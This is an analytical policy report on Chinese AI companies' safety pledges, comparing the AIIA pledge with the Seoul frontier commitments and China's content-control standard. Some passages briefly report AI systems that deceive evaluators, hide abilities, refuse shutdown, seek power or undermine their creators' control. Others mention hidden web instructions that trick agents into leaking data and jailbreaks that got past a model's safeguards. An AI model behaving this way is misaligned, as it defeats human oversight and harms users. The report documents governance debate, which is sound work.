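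Political sensitivity seems less likely, because prominent speakers discussed human control at the same conference. Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped CAICT present the 2025 Framework, released a much more detailed risk framework with Concordia AI at about the same time. It has red lines and early warning signs for dangers including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, so anyone drafting the companies' pledge had explicit wording available.

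Finally, companies that sell agents or robots may have disliked seeing their products next to the word "uncontrollable", but there is no evidence that any company objected to it.

### The agent pledge and later texts

AIIA returned to the subject of agents in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety through the alliance. It would be hard to write such commitments without touching on loss of control, since an agent acts on a user's behalf with less supervision than a chatbot. But it is unclear whether the pledge is more specific about this risk than the 2024 text, because Concordia AI gives the number of companies but not their names or the pledge's wording. SESEC's account of AIIA's plenary that week lists a joint initiative on environmentally friendly AI and six research outputs, but not the agent pledge.

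Chinese institutions' writing about agents at the time gives a rough idea of what the pledge might contain. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database published a warning about OpenClaw, an agent program then spreading quickly in China. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plug-ins, agents that misread what users want, and web pages with hidden instructions that trick an agent into leaking data. AIIA responded to OpenClaw by collecting good practice from cloud providers and running security tests.

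A Chinese report on standards for agent security similarly focuses on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets these measures as showing some concern about loss of human control. AIIA's pledge may combine operational security with human intervention in the same way, which would make it closer to the 2019 draft than to the 2025 Framework.

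Two later pledges on agents came from other organisations. One is the personal data pact that the China Internet Association released in July 2026. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained its contents at the launch, which concern risks in collecting, storing and processing data, according to *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). Xu Peng, the chief executive of one signatory, Lianshang Group, publicly promised to follow the pact, so at least one executive is evidently willing to discuss data protection by name as a risk.

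The second, a convention on the development of agents, appeared on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. CAICT and a group of companies, 20 organisations in all, drafted it under the China Federation of Internet Societies. They included Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and 360, which had all signed the December 2024 pledge. 凤凰网's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures. Four are about connecting agents to one another or spreading their use, and the other four cover trust, security, governance and users' rights. None of the headings mentions loss of control, although the measures on security or governance could cover it.

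AIIA does not appear to have revised its general pledge again. The issue titles of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from May to late October 2026 mention no new AIIA pledge, though a small revision might not make it into a title. According to a September title, China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Companies that wanted to mention either risk in a joint pledge could by then have cited the regulator.

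## Whether "safety" in the pledge means catastrophic risk or political content control

Two analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the pledge because *anquan* has such a broad meaning and the pledge names so few dangers. Singer, writing a month after the companies signed, saw a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied in July 2025 that this convergence was imaginary, because the signatories work under a standard that puts the regime's political security first. If Colville is right, the companies were not addressing catastrophic risk when they signed, and their executives did not need protection.

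### The case for convergence

Singer's main evidence is that the wording of the pledge, like that of the Seoul commitments, includes red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal teams responsible for safety. Singer also explains that China would present borrowed ideas as its own because an idea with Chinese roots is easier to defend at home. China therefore often launches a domestic version before it joins an international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks.

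Singer admits that the two texts differ. The Chinese one has more on data and infrastructure security, while the Seoul commitments are mainly about red lines, which the Chinese text lacks. Singer guesses that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI and would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The comparison is weakest on red-teaming. Singer describes both documents as promising it "to identify severe threats". That fairly describes the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to test frontier models for novel threats, as ITPro reported. The Chinese companies promised red-teaming without naming any threat, so they could keep that promise while looking for entirely different things.

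### Colville's evidence, checked against the standard

Colville relies on a national standard for generative AI services, available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 main safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Under the standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. According to Colville, a model must pass the internet regulator's requirements before it can legally launch in China. The Jamestown Foundation notes that the requirement to uphold core socialist values goes back to the main regulation on generative AI, which dates from 2023.

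Most of this is correct, but the authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, not in March. The questions are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text has the firmer requirement that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output be free of all 31 risks.

Colville's count of 10 signatories among the standard's contributors is right if subsidiaries count as their parent companies, as with Alibaba's cloud subsidiary. Including a China Telecom affiliate would make it 11. But the standard had 41 drafting organisations, and CAICT, which led the work on the pledge, was not among them. Neither were Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance, whose public chatbots have to follow the same content rules. The overlap shows that many signatories knew the standard well, but not that they understood the pledge as a restatement of it.

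The list of risks is also less political than its first heading suggests:

- Eight risks come under core socialist values. They include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also the promotion of terrorism, violence and pornography.
- Nine are forms of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy.
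- Two are inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

The appendix recommends at least 50 questions for each risk under its first two headings, a total of at least 400 on core socialist values and 450 on discrimination. It recommends at least 20 for each of the other risks. After meeting these minimums, a developer with the minimum of 2,000 questions could choose the subjects of 870 of them. Politics has clearer priority in the keyword lists used for screening, which need at least 200 keywords for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each form of discrimination.

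None of the 31 risks on the list is about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. The list also omits deception and self-replication, which TC260's earlier guidance had mentioned. When officials turned *anquan* into detailed requirements for public chatbots, they kept the content rules and dropped the long-term dangers. These omissions support Colville's reading better than the number of companies involved does, and Colville could have made more of them.

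Colville also asked Zhipu's, Alibaba's and DeepSeek's chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and instead gave stock statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. When Colville asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that there was no such process.

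These answers show that the companies follow the content rules, but they would have to do that without any pledge, so the answers are poor evidence of what the companies meant by signing one. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain much clearer promises about extreme risks, and its model still denied that Taiwan had democratised, so a company can evidently censor its chatbot and also make promises about catastrophic risk.

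### One red-team test, four results

Suppose a signatory wants to release a new chatbot to the Chinese public and has specialists red-team it. The standard's main test is whether 90 percent of the chatbot's output is acceptable. The pledge's second commitment requires red-teaming before a release or an update, with particular attention to reasoning and fields such as medicine and law. Whether the company meets the standard or the pledge depends on what the specialists look for and when they test.

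| What the company does | Content standard | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, the team tests reasoning and tries to provoke separatist slogans, insults and bad medical advice, covering all 31 risks. 94 percent of the output is clean. | Met | Met |
| Before release, the team looks for help with nerve agents and tests the model's reasoning in medicine and law, but skips politics. Only 85 percent of the output is clean. | Not met | Met |
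| The company passes the first test, then releases a minor update without testing it. | Met | Not met |
| The company releases the model untested and looks for help with nerve agents afterwards. Only 85 percent of the output is clean. | Not met | Not met |

The third result is possible because the standard calls for a new safety assessment only after important updates, while the pledge covers updates in general. In the first case, the company can also say that it tested the model in healthcare and finance, two fields the pledge singles out, because the 31 risks include badly wrong answers in medical and financial services.

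Questions about nerve agents do not affect any of the four results. In the second case, the company would still have kept the pledge if the team had left them out. The 90 percent pass mark also suggests that the standard was written with content in mind. A 10 percent failure rate is a nuisance to a regulator if the failures are objectionable answers, but it is disastrous if they are usable instructions for a nerve agent.

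The pledge may still add to what the law requires. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, is one of the standard's named drafters. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. A company that red-teams every release therefore does more than the law requires, whatever risks it tests for. Some signatories do consider dangers outside the list of 31. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk.

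### How officials have widened the word

Officials used *anquan* to cover loss of control before the companies signed. A safety framework issued under CAC's guidance in September 2024 stated that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This supports Singer, because a company that promised *anquan* three months later was using a word that already covered these risks in official use. But the pledge's drafters could have borrowed the official language on loss of control, and they wrote only of "uncontrollable elements".

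The second version of the framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Progress was uneven even within TC260, the committee that wrote the framework. *AI Safety in China* noted that the committee's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, published the same month, did not explicitly address frontier risks.

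Two months later, a government white paper on arms control warned of growing risks from the combination of AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI thinks this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But Arcesati warned that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers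 understand it.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) records different impressions of the same conference. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that safety in practice meant security and information control. Graylin also found that the leading AI developers generally treated safety as compliance and had little interest in loss of control. Triolo thought the meaning of *anquan* (safety or security) was beginning to change, and pointed to work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutions. Both could be right, since they were mostly describing different groups. Graylin's account is more relevant to the pledge because companies signed the pledge, but his account rests on private conversations a year and a half after the signing.

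The third version of the framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes furthest on catastrophic risk. It calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks and for timely action against threats to human survival. It also describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse to shut down. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that companies helped to draft it, so at least some Chinese firms have worked on an official text that explicitly covers these dangers. The framework still lists illegal output as a risk, so officials have widened *anquan* to include catastrophic risk without removing content control.

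### Can the pledge count as a statement about catastrophe?

Neither version of the pledge mentions political content, which is a good answer to Colville from Singer's side. The law already required the companies to control such content, so they had little reason to promise it again. AIIA had also addressed content in its earlier pledge on recommendation algorithms, so it could have done so here. Colville's description of the pledge as putting political security first therefore comes from the standard, not from what the companies promised in December 2024.

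But Colville's argument can hold even if the pledge doesn't mention politics. A company that has made a vague promise and must also pass a compulsory test will be tempted to count the test towards the promise. CAICT's own description of Chinese practice suggests this is likely. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT also gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

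CAICT, the organisation behind the pledge, clearly regards AI-aided cyberattack, and not only content, as a matter of *anquan*. With the same report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, in which people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

Colville is probably right about the tests that many signatories would use to show compliance, and Singer is right that the text leaves room for work on extreme risks. But most of the pledge is about reliable products, protected data and secure infrastructure, rather than censorship or catastrophic risk. A foreign government would therefore be mistaken to treat the 17 signatures as acknowledgements of catastrophic risk.

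This weakens the idea that the pledge protects executives, since a founder needs little protection when promising to test models and encrypt data. The ambiguity could still help a company present its signature abroad as a commitment to frontier safety and at home as compliance with the content rules. There is no evidence that any signatory has done this, and a company could do the same with a vague promise made alone.

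## Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments seven months before the AIIA pledge. The commitments were stricter than the pledge, and no Chinese ministry or industry body had endorsed them. If Chinese companies generally want official backing at home before they promise anything about AI risk, Zhipu's decision to sign needs an explanation.

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. In January 2025, Singer ranked the company third by market share among Chinese firms selling language models to businesses.

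### What Zhipu promised

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In the text that the UK government published with South Korea, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France. The framework has to cover four steps:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers how people might misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.
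2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of intolerable situations.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds.
4. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme case it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

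Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to help an amateur shut down a power grid. Tests show that its new model can do this, so the company adds filters and tests again. If the model still helps the testers do it, the company can't release the model, and if no safeguard will work, it has to stop developing the model. Under the AIIA pledge, the same company would have met its commitment just by red-teaming the model before release.

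The Seoul text does not name any specific catastrophe. It does not mention biological weapons or AI escaping human control, so it is no more explicit on this point than the AIIA pledge. But each Seoul signatory has to supply its own examples of catastrophic risks, in a document under its own name. Executives who wanted to avoid the subject would find that much harder than signing a text somebody else had written.

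The commitments also have large gaps. A company that trails the leaders could argue that its models are not frontier AI, so the promises don't apply yet, though Zhipu is not known to have argued this. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The text sets no penalty for a company that publishes nothing.

### The two pledges compared

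| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA pledge (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Convenor | UK and South Korean governments | AIIA, with CAICT as its secretariat |
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general |
| Thresholds | Each company sets thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples | Each company defines its own risk baselines |
| Stopping rule | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
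| Deadline | Published framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None in the text; CAICT later asked for details by 15 March 2025 |
| Model weights | Protection of unreleased weights against theft | Suitable precautions for open releases, nothing on theft |

The foreign convenors had limited power over signatories. Companies are supposed to set their thresholds with input from their "home governments" as appropriate, which the text defines as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. They are also supposed to share information too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home government. Zhipu's home government is the Chinese government, so the company did not promise to let British officials inspect anything.

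SCMP's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024) reported that a broader declaration by governments backed the companies' pledge. The Chinese government was not among the signatories, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists as ten countries and the European Union.

### MiniMax and 01.AI

The organisers of the Seoul commitments had wanted more Chinese companies to sign, and approached some before the summit. Singer writes that the companies' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but does not say which companies the organisers approached or what reasons those companies gave for staying out.

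Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated the official list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four new signatories as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the three Chinese signatories that Concordia AI counted that spring.

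Both start-ups had signed the AIIA pledge about six weeks before they signed the Seoul commitments, as one would expect if domestic approval came first. The timing of the Seoul signatures is odd because they came just three days before the Paris summit opened, and the summit was the deadline for publishing a framework. Either the organisers did not expect latecomers to meet the deadline or nobody was taking it very seriously.

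The other 14 signatories of the AIIA pledge did not sign the Seoul commitments in February. Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek had still not signed by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, and a panel of experts grade nine AI companies on safety.

### Why Zhipu signed

The closest thing to an explanation from Zhipu is a quotation from its chief executive, Zhang Peng, in the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Zhang said that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) brought a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". His statement does not mention thresholds or the promise to stop, or indicate why Zhipu agreed when other Chinese companies did not.

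Zhipu may have signed for the publicity. The press release described the 16 companies as the most significant in AI worldwide, and it listed Zhipu, a five-year-old Beijing start-up, beside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That would have been valuable to a company looking for investors and customers, and Zhipu would not have to publish a framework for almost nine months.

It is harder to show that Zhipu needed to reassure foreign customers in May 2024, because its known strength was in selling to Chinese businesses. Its foreign ambitions are clearer later. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List over alleged military ties, which Zhipu denies. The list restricts American companies from supplying technology to listed firms. The Biggish, a technology news site, reports that Zhipu then turned towards Southeast Asia and the Middle East and presented itself as aligned with international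 safety standards. Having signed the Seoul commitments would help Zhipu sell itself that way, but this doesn't show that it had such sales in mind when it signed.

Zhipu's leaders may also have been sincere in signing. The company has continued to deal with foreign safety organisations voluntarily. Of the three Chinese companies in the 2026 index, only Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and in October 2025 Zhang signed the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. It is hard to see how Zhipu would profit from that. But both actions came long after Seoul, and a desire for a good reputation abroad would explain them almost as well as real concern about risk.

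There is no public sign that Chinese officials approved the signature in advance, but Zhipu had reasons to think it was politically safe. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, and the UK government presented the new commitments as building on it. The UK's press release also carried praise from well-connected Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua (the university Zhipu came from), and Zeng Yi, whom AI Frontiers later listed among the leaders of CnAISDA. With these connections, Zhipu could also have asked somebody in government privately.

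The Chinese authorities did not visibly punish Zhipu after it signed, either. It was among the first companies to sign the AIIA pledge that December. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, in Hong Kong, at a valuation of $7 billion, and CAISI reports that it later announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai. Zhipu's listing, unlike Ant's, went ahead, which suggests that a Chinese company could make a promise to foreign governments about extreme risks and carry on as before. The only identifiable setback came from the US government, eight months after the signing, and the signature evidently did not prevent it.

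### The missing framework

Zhipu missed the Paris deadline. In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu still had not published a framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. Zhipu confirmed this by choosing "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" in the questionnaire. It does not appear to have published one since.

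When asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and controllable, Zhipu said it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained about the solutions. This would be a weak reason for withholding the framework too, because the Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops if they explain the changes publicly. Zhipu could have published a rough framework in 2025 and corrected it later, as other companies did with theirs.

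Some of Zhipu's other answers suggest that it has parts of a framework in private:

- It has a written policy of telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk.
- It has an emergency plan with a named commander, and had run at least one live drill in the previous year.
- Its safety team has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

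The first answer is the most interesting, because a company can only report that a model has crossed a threshold if it has set one. But the Future of Life Institute could not verify the answers, and outsiders do not know where Zhipu's threshold lies or which risks it covers. The Seoul text calls for thresholds that make it possible to assess whether they have been breached, and outsiders cannot assess that if the threshold is secret.

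When Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, it held back the weights for a time because of cybersecurity risk. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in at least 64 percent of simulated attacks. Without a published framework, readers can't compare that result with a level of risk Zhipu had called intolerable, or tell whether Zhipu had rules that applied and followed them.

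### How the Western signatories did

Most large Western developers did publish a safety policy. By March 2025 METR (2025) was analysing nine company policies beyond those it had already examined, and noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to Seoul. Of the seven Seoul signatories in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a framework, while Zhipu and Mistral, the leading French developer, had not. The French government helped sponsor the Seoul Declaration and hosted the summit that set the deadline, so political caution about foreign pledges can't be the only reason companies fail to publish.

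Publishing a framework is also a fairly low bar. The panel gave xAI a failing grade overall, below Zhipu's D-minus. Several of the companies that met the deadline have since weakened the promise that made the Seoul commitments distinctive. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to a red line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's February 2026 policy turned earlier binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

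The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they give reasons, but it contains no exception to the stopping rule for companies whose rivals continue development. On paper, then, the Western companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework but later backed away from their promise to stop, while Zhipu never published a framework.

The leading American companies' recent conduct has been better than these revisions suggest. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal model training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models from November to January. Zhipu's record is worse than that of the leading American companies, mainly because those companies have given outsiders something to hold them to.

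### A framework from a company that never signed

Liu's article is mainly about a risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek signed the AIIA pledge but not the Seoul commitments, yet its policy contains most of what Seoul signatories were supposed to produce. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts new models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest existing ones, and it will release the weights of a top-tier model only if tests show that the remaining risk is far enough below its red lines.

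As Liu describes it, this rule applies to releases, so DeepSeek has not promised to stop developing a dangerous model. The rule still goes well beyond anything Zhipu has published. MiniMax, which joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, has also become more cautious. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported that MiniMax had left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and would offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. This precaution covers only one model, however, and a framework would have to state the rule behind it.

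By late 2026, then, a signature on the Seoul commitments was a poor guide to which Chinese companies had explained their limits in public.

### Does one signature against 17 show a need for cover?

The fourth expectation was that companies would hesitate to sign a pledge without official backing at home. One Chinese company signed in Seoul and 17 signed the AIIA pledge seven months later, which fits this expectation, but the contrast is exaggerated because the two pledges sought different kinds of companies. The Seoul organisers wanted developers of the most advanced models, and France and Canada also supplied only one company each. AIIA recruited more widely, and its signatories included telecoms companies and the security firm 360, which might not have been included in any pledge on frontier models. The absence of leading Chinese model developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, from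 the Seoul commitments is harder to explain.

Other Chinese companies may have stayed out of the Seoul commitments because they needed cover at home for signing an international pledge. The best evidence is that MiniMax and 01.AI signed the AIIA pledge before the Seoul commitments. But if the AIIA pledge had given companies all the cover they needed, more of its signatories should have joined the Seoul commitments afterwards.

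A simpler explanation is that the Seoul commitments required more. Alibaba could sign the AIIA pledge without changing much, but in Seoul it would have had to publish thresholds and promise to abandon a model that crossed them. A company might refuse those terms without considering the Chinese government at all. The foreign sponsors may also have deterred companies, whatever the text said about risk, particularly since China was absent from the governments' declaration.

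DeepSeek's new policy shows that a Chinese company can now publish red lines under its own name, which suggests but does not prove that strict terms were never unthinkable. DeepSeek published the policy after Xi Jinping had spoken about human control of AI and TC260 had written about catastrophic risks, so it could cite official statements that did not exist in May 2024.

A pledge with Seoul's terms and a Chinese sponsor would distinguish between the explanations. If Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent signed it, they probably stayed out in 2024 for lack of official backing. If they refused, the terms probably put them off. CAICT could have run a similar test when it revised the AIIA pledge in July 2025, but the revision doesn't require companies to publish thresholds and has no stopping rule.

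Even a clear result would be better evidence about companies than about the people who run them. A company may avoid a foreign pledge to protect its licences, its state customers or its standing with a ministry, and these reasons apply whether or not its founder is named. The chief executive of Zhipu, the one Chinese company that signed at the summit, was quoted by name in a British government press release.

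## Who is named and who speaks: companies, officials and executives

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments as a company, and its chief executive also personally endorsed them. If Chinese executives use joint pledges to avoid personal attribution, such endorsements are likely to be rare, and executives are likely to say less about danger in their own names than their companies do in the AIIA pledge.

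### Whose promise it is

In the 2024 text from the China AI Industry Alliance, the companies make the promises, but some of the 17 registered names at the bottom are hard to recognise. ByteDance appears only through its cloud subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, and DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest" in the unofficial English version. A casual reader could miss two of China's best-known AI developers. The unfamiliar names are probably an accident of legal drafting and translation, since companies also sign contracts under their registered names.

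In the 2025 text, the members of CnAISDA, which include universities and think tanks, promise to treat the commitments as "our code of conduct". CAICT evidently meant only the companies to red-team models before release and encrypt business data, because its announcement says it will put the text into practice together with the companies that signed. According to Concordia AI, five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and ZTE.

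Of the pledge's organisers, CAICT president Yu Xiaohui spoke most plainly about danger at the July 2025 launch. Yu called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the remarks significant because of CAICT's influence on AI policy and standards.

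An official talked about weapons while the companies signed a text about "high-risk scenarios", as the protection hypothesis would predict. But Yu was speaking at a session that a vice mayor of Shanghai had opened, so an executive who wanted to repeat the warning the next day could have quoted Yu. If executives still avoided the subject, that weakens fear as an explanation.

The one reason the texts give for making such promises is to earn trust. CAICT's announcement adds that the revision shows the Chinese industry's determination and openness, and that foreign colleagues at the conference praised China's voluntary commitments. None of this mentions executives or explains why the companies signed a single text instead of each writing its own. That is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since an organiser who wanted to shield executives would have little reason to announce it.

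### The safety leader in Commitment I

Under Commitment I of the pledge, each company designates a leader responsible for AI safety. This gives the authorities somebody to summon when something goes wrong, so a company that wanted to keep individuals out of the matter entirely would be unlikely to agree to it.

No signatory appears to have announced who its designated leader is. The closest public equivalent is Li Huidi of China Mobile. In its account of a forum, Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance (I-AIIG) identified Li as a vice president and the chief cybersecurity officer of the company. But nothing connects Li's post with the pledge, and large companies had chief cybersecurity officers long before they had AI safety teams.

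The requirement to name a person responsible for safety may just reflect standard Chinese compliance practice. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to appoint a person responsible for network security, and the Chinese wording of Commitment I (明确安全负责人) is very similar. Lawyers at the 17 companies probably saw it as routine.

Leaving names out of the public text would also do little to protect anyone from the state. Jack Ma and Zhang Yiming got into trouble with officials, and officials can ask a company who is in charge of safety. CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety teams in early 2025. Omitting names may keep executives out of the newspapers, which would help somewhat if a newspaper quotation is what starts the trouble, but it wouldn't help an executive whom a regulator had already decided to hold responsible.

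### Statements that individuals have signed

Individuals have signed much stronger texts than the pledge. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Its notable signatories include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no head of a mainland Chinese AI company. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signatories at launch: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

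Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the statement only after moving to a university. The absence of serving executives is hard to interpret, because the American organisation behind the statement may not have approached them and most Chinese developers had only just begun to release chatbots.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese academics' signatures on the extinction statement and Chinese participation in the Bletchley summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. If so, named individuals took the first risk, and the companies that signed AIIA's pledge in 2024 benefited.

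The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a better comparison, because Chinese scientists helped found them and two of the first four meetings took place in China. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the meetings. Each meeting has produced a statement that participants sign personally. The series' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and a fuller version, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, show who signed the first four statements.

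| Meeting | What the statement warns of | Signatories from Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks to humanity from uncontrolled frontier AI development | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that replicates itself, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps build weapons of mass destruction | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (AsiaInfo) |
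| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe from loss of human control or malicious use | Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that already undermine their creators' control | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) |

Zhang Peng's signature is the most informative because Zhang runs a company that later signed the AIIA pledge. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reported that the Beijing statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The statement proposed prohibiting the kinds of AI system in the table, along with systems that improve themselves autonomously or enable cyberattacks. Zhang signed it two months before the Seoul summit and nine months before the AIIA pledge, when no joint Chinese text on the subject existed.

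Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus. It was far blunter than the pledge, warning that future AI might deceive people and escape human control, and calling for red lines that outsiders could verify. StepFun was not among the pledge's first 17 signatories or the five that followed, and the total was still 22 in January 2026.

Two others who signed in Shanghai hold posts in AIIA itself. Wei Kai directs CAICT's AI institute and chairs the alliance's general working group. Hu Naying, also at CAICT, chairs a governance group within the alliance's safety committee. The meeting ended on 25 July 2025, and the next day CAICT released the revised pledge without the phrase "uncontrollable elements". Senior people at AIIA had put their names to a warning about loss of control that same week, which makes it even less likely that the drafters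 thought the subject too sensitive to mention.

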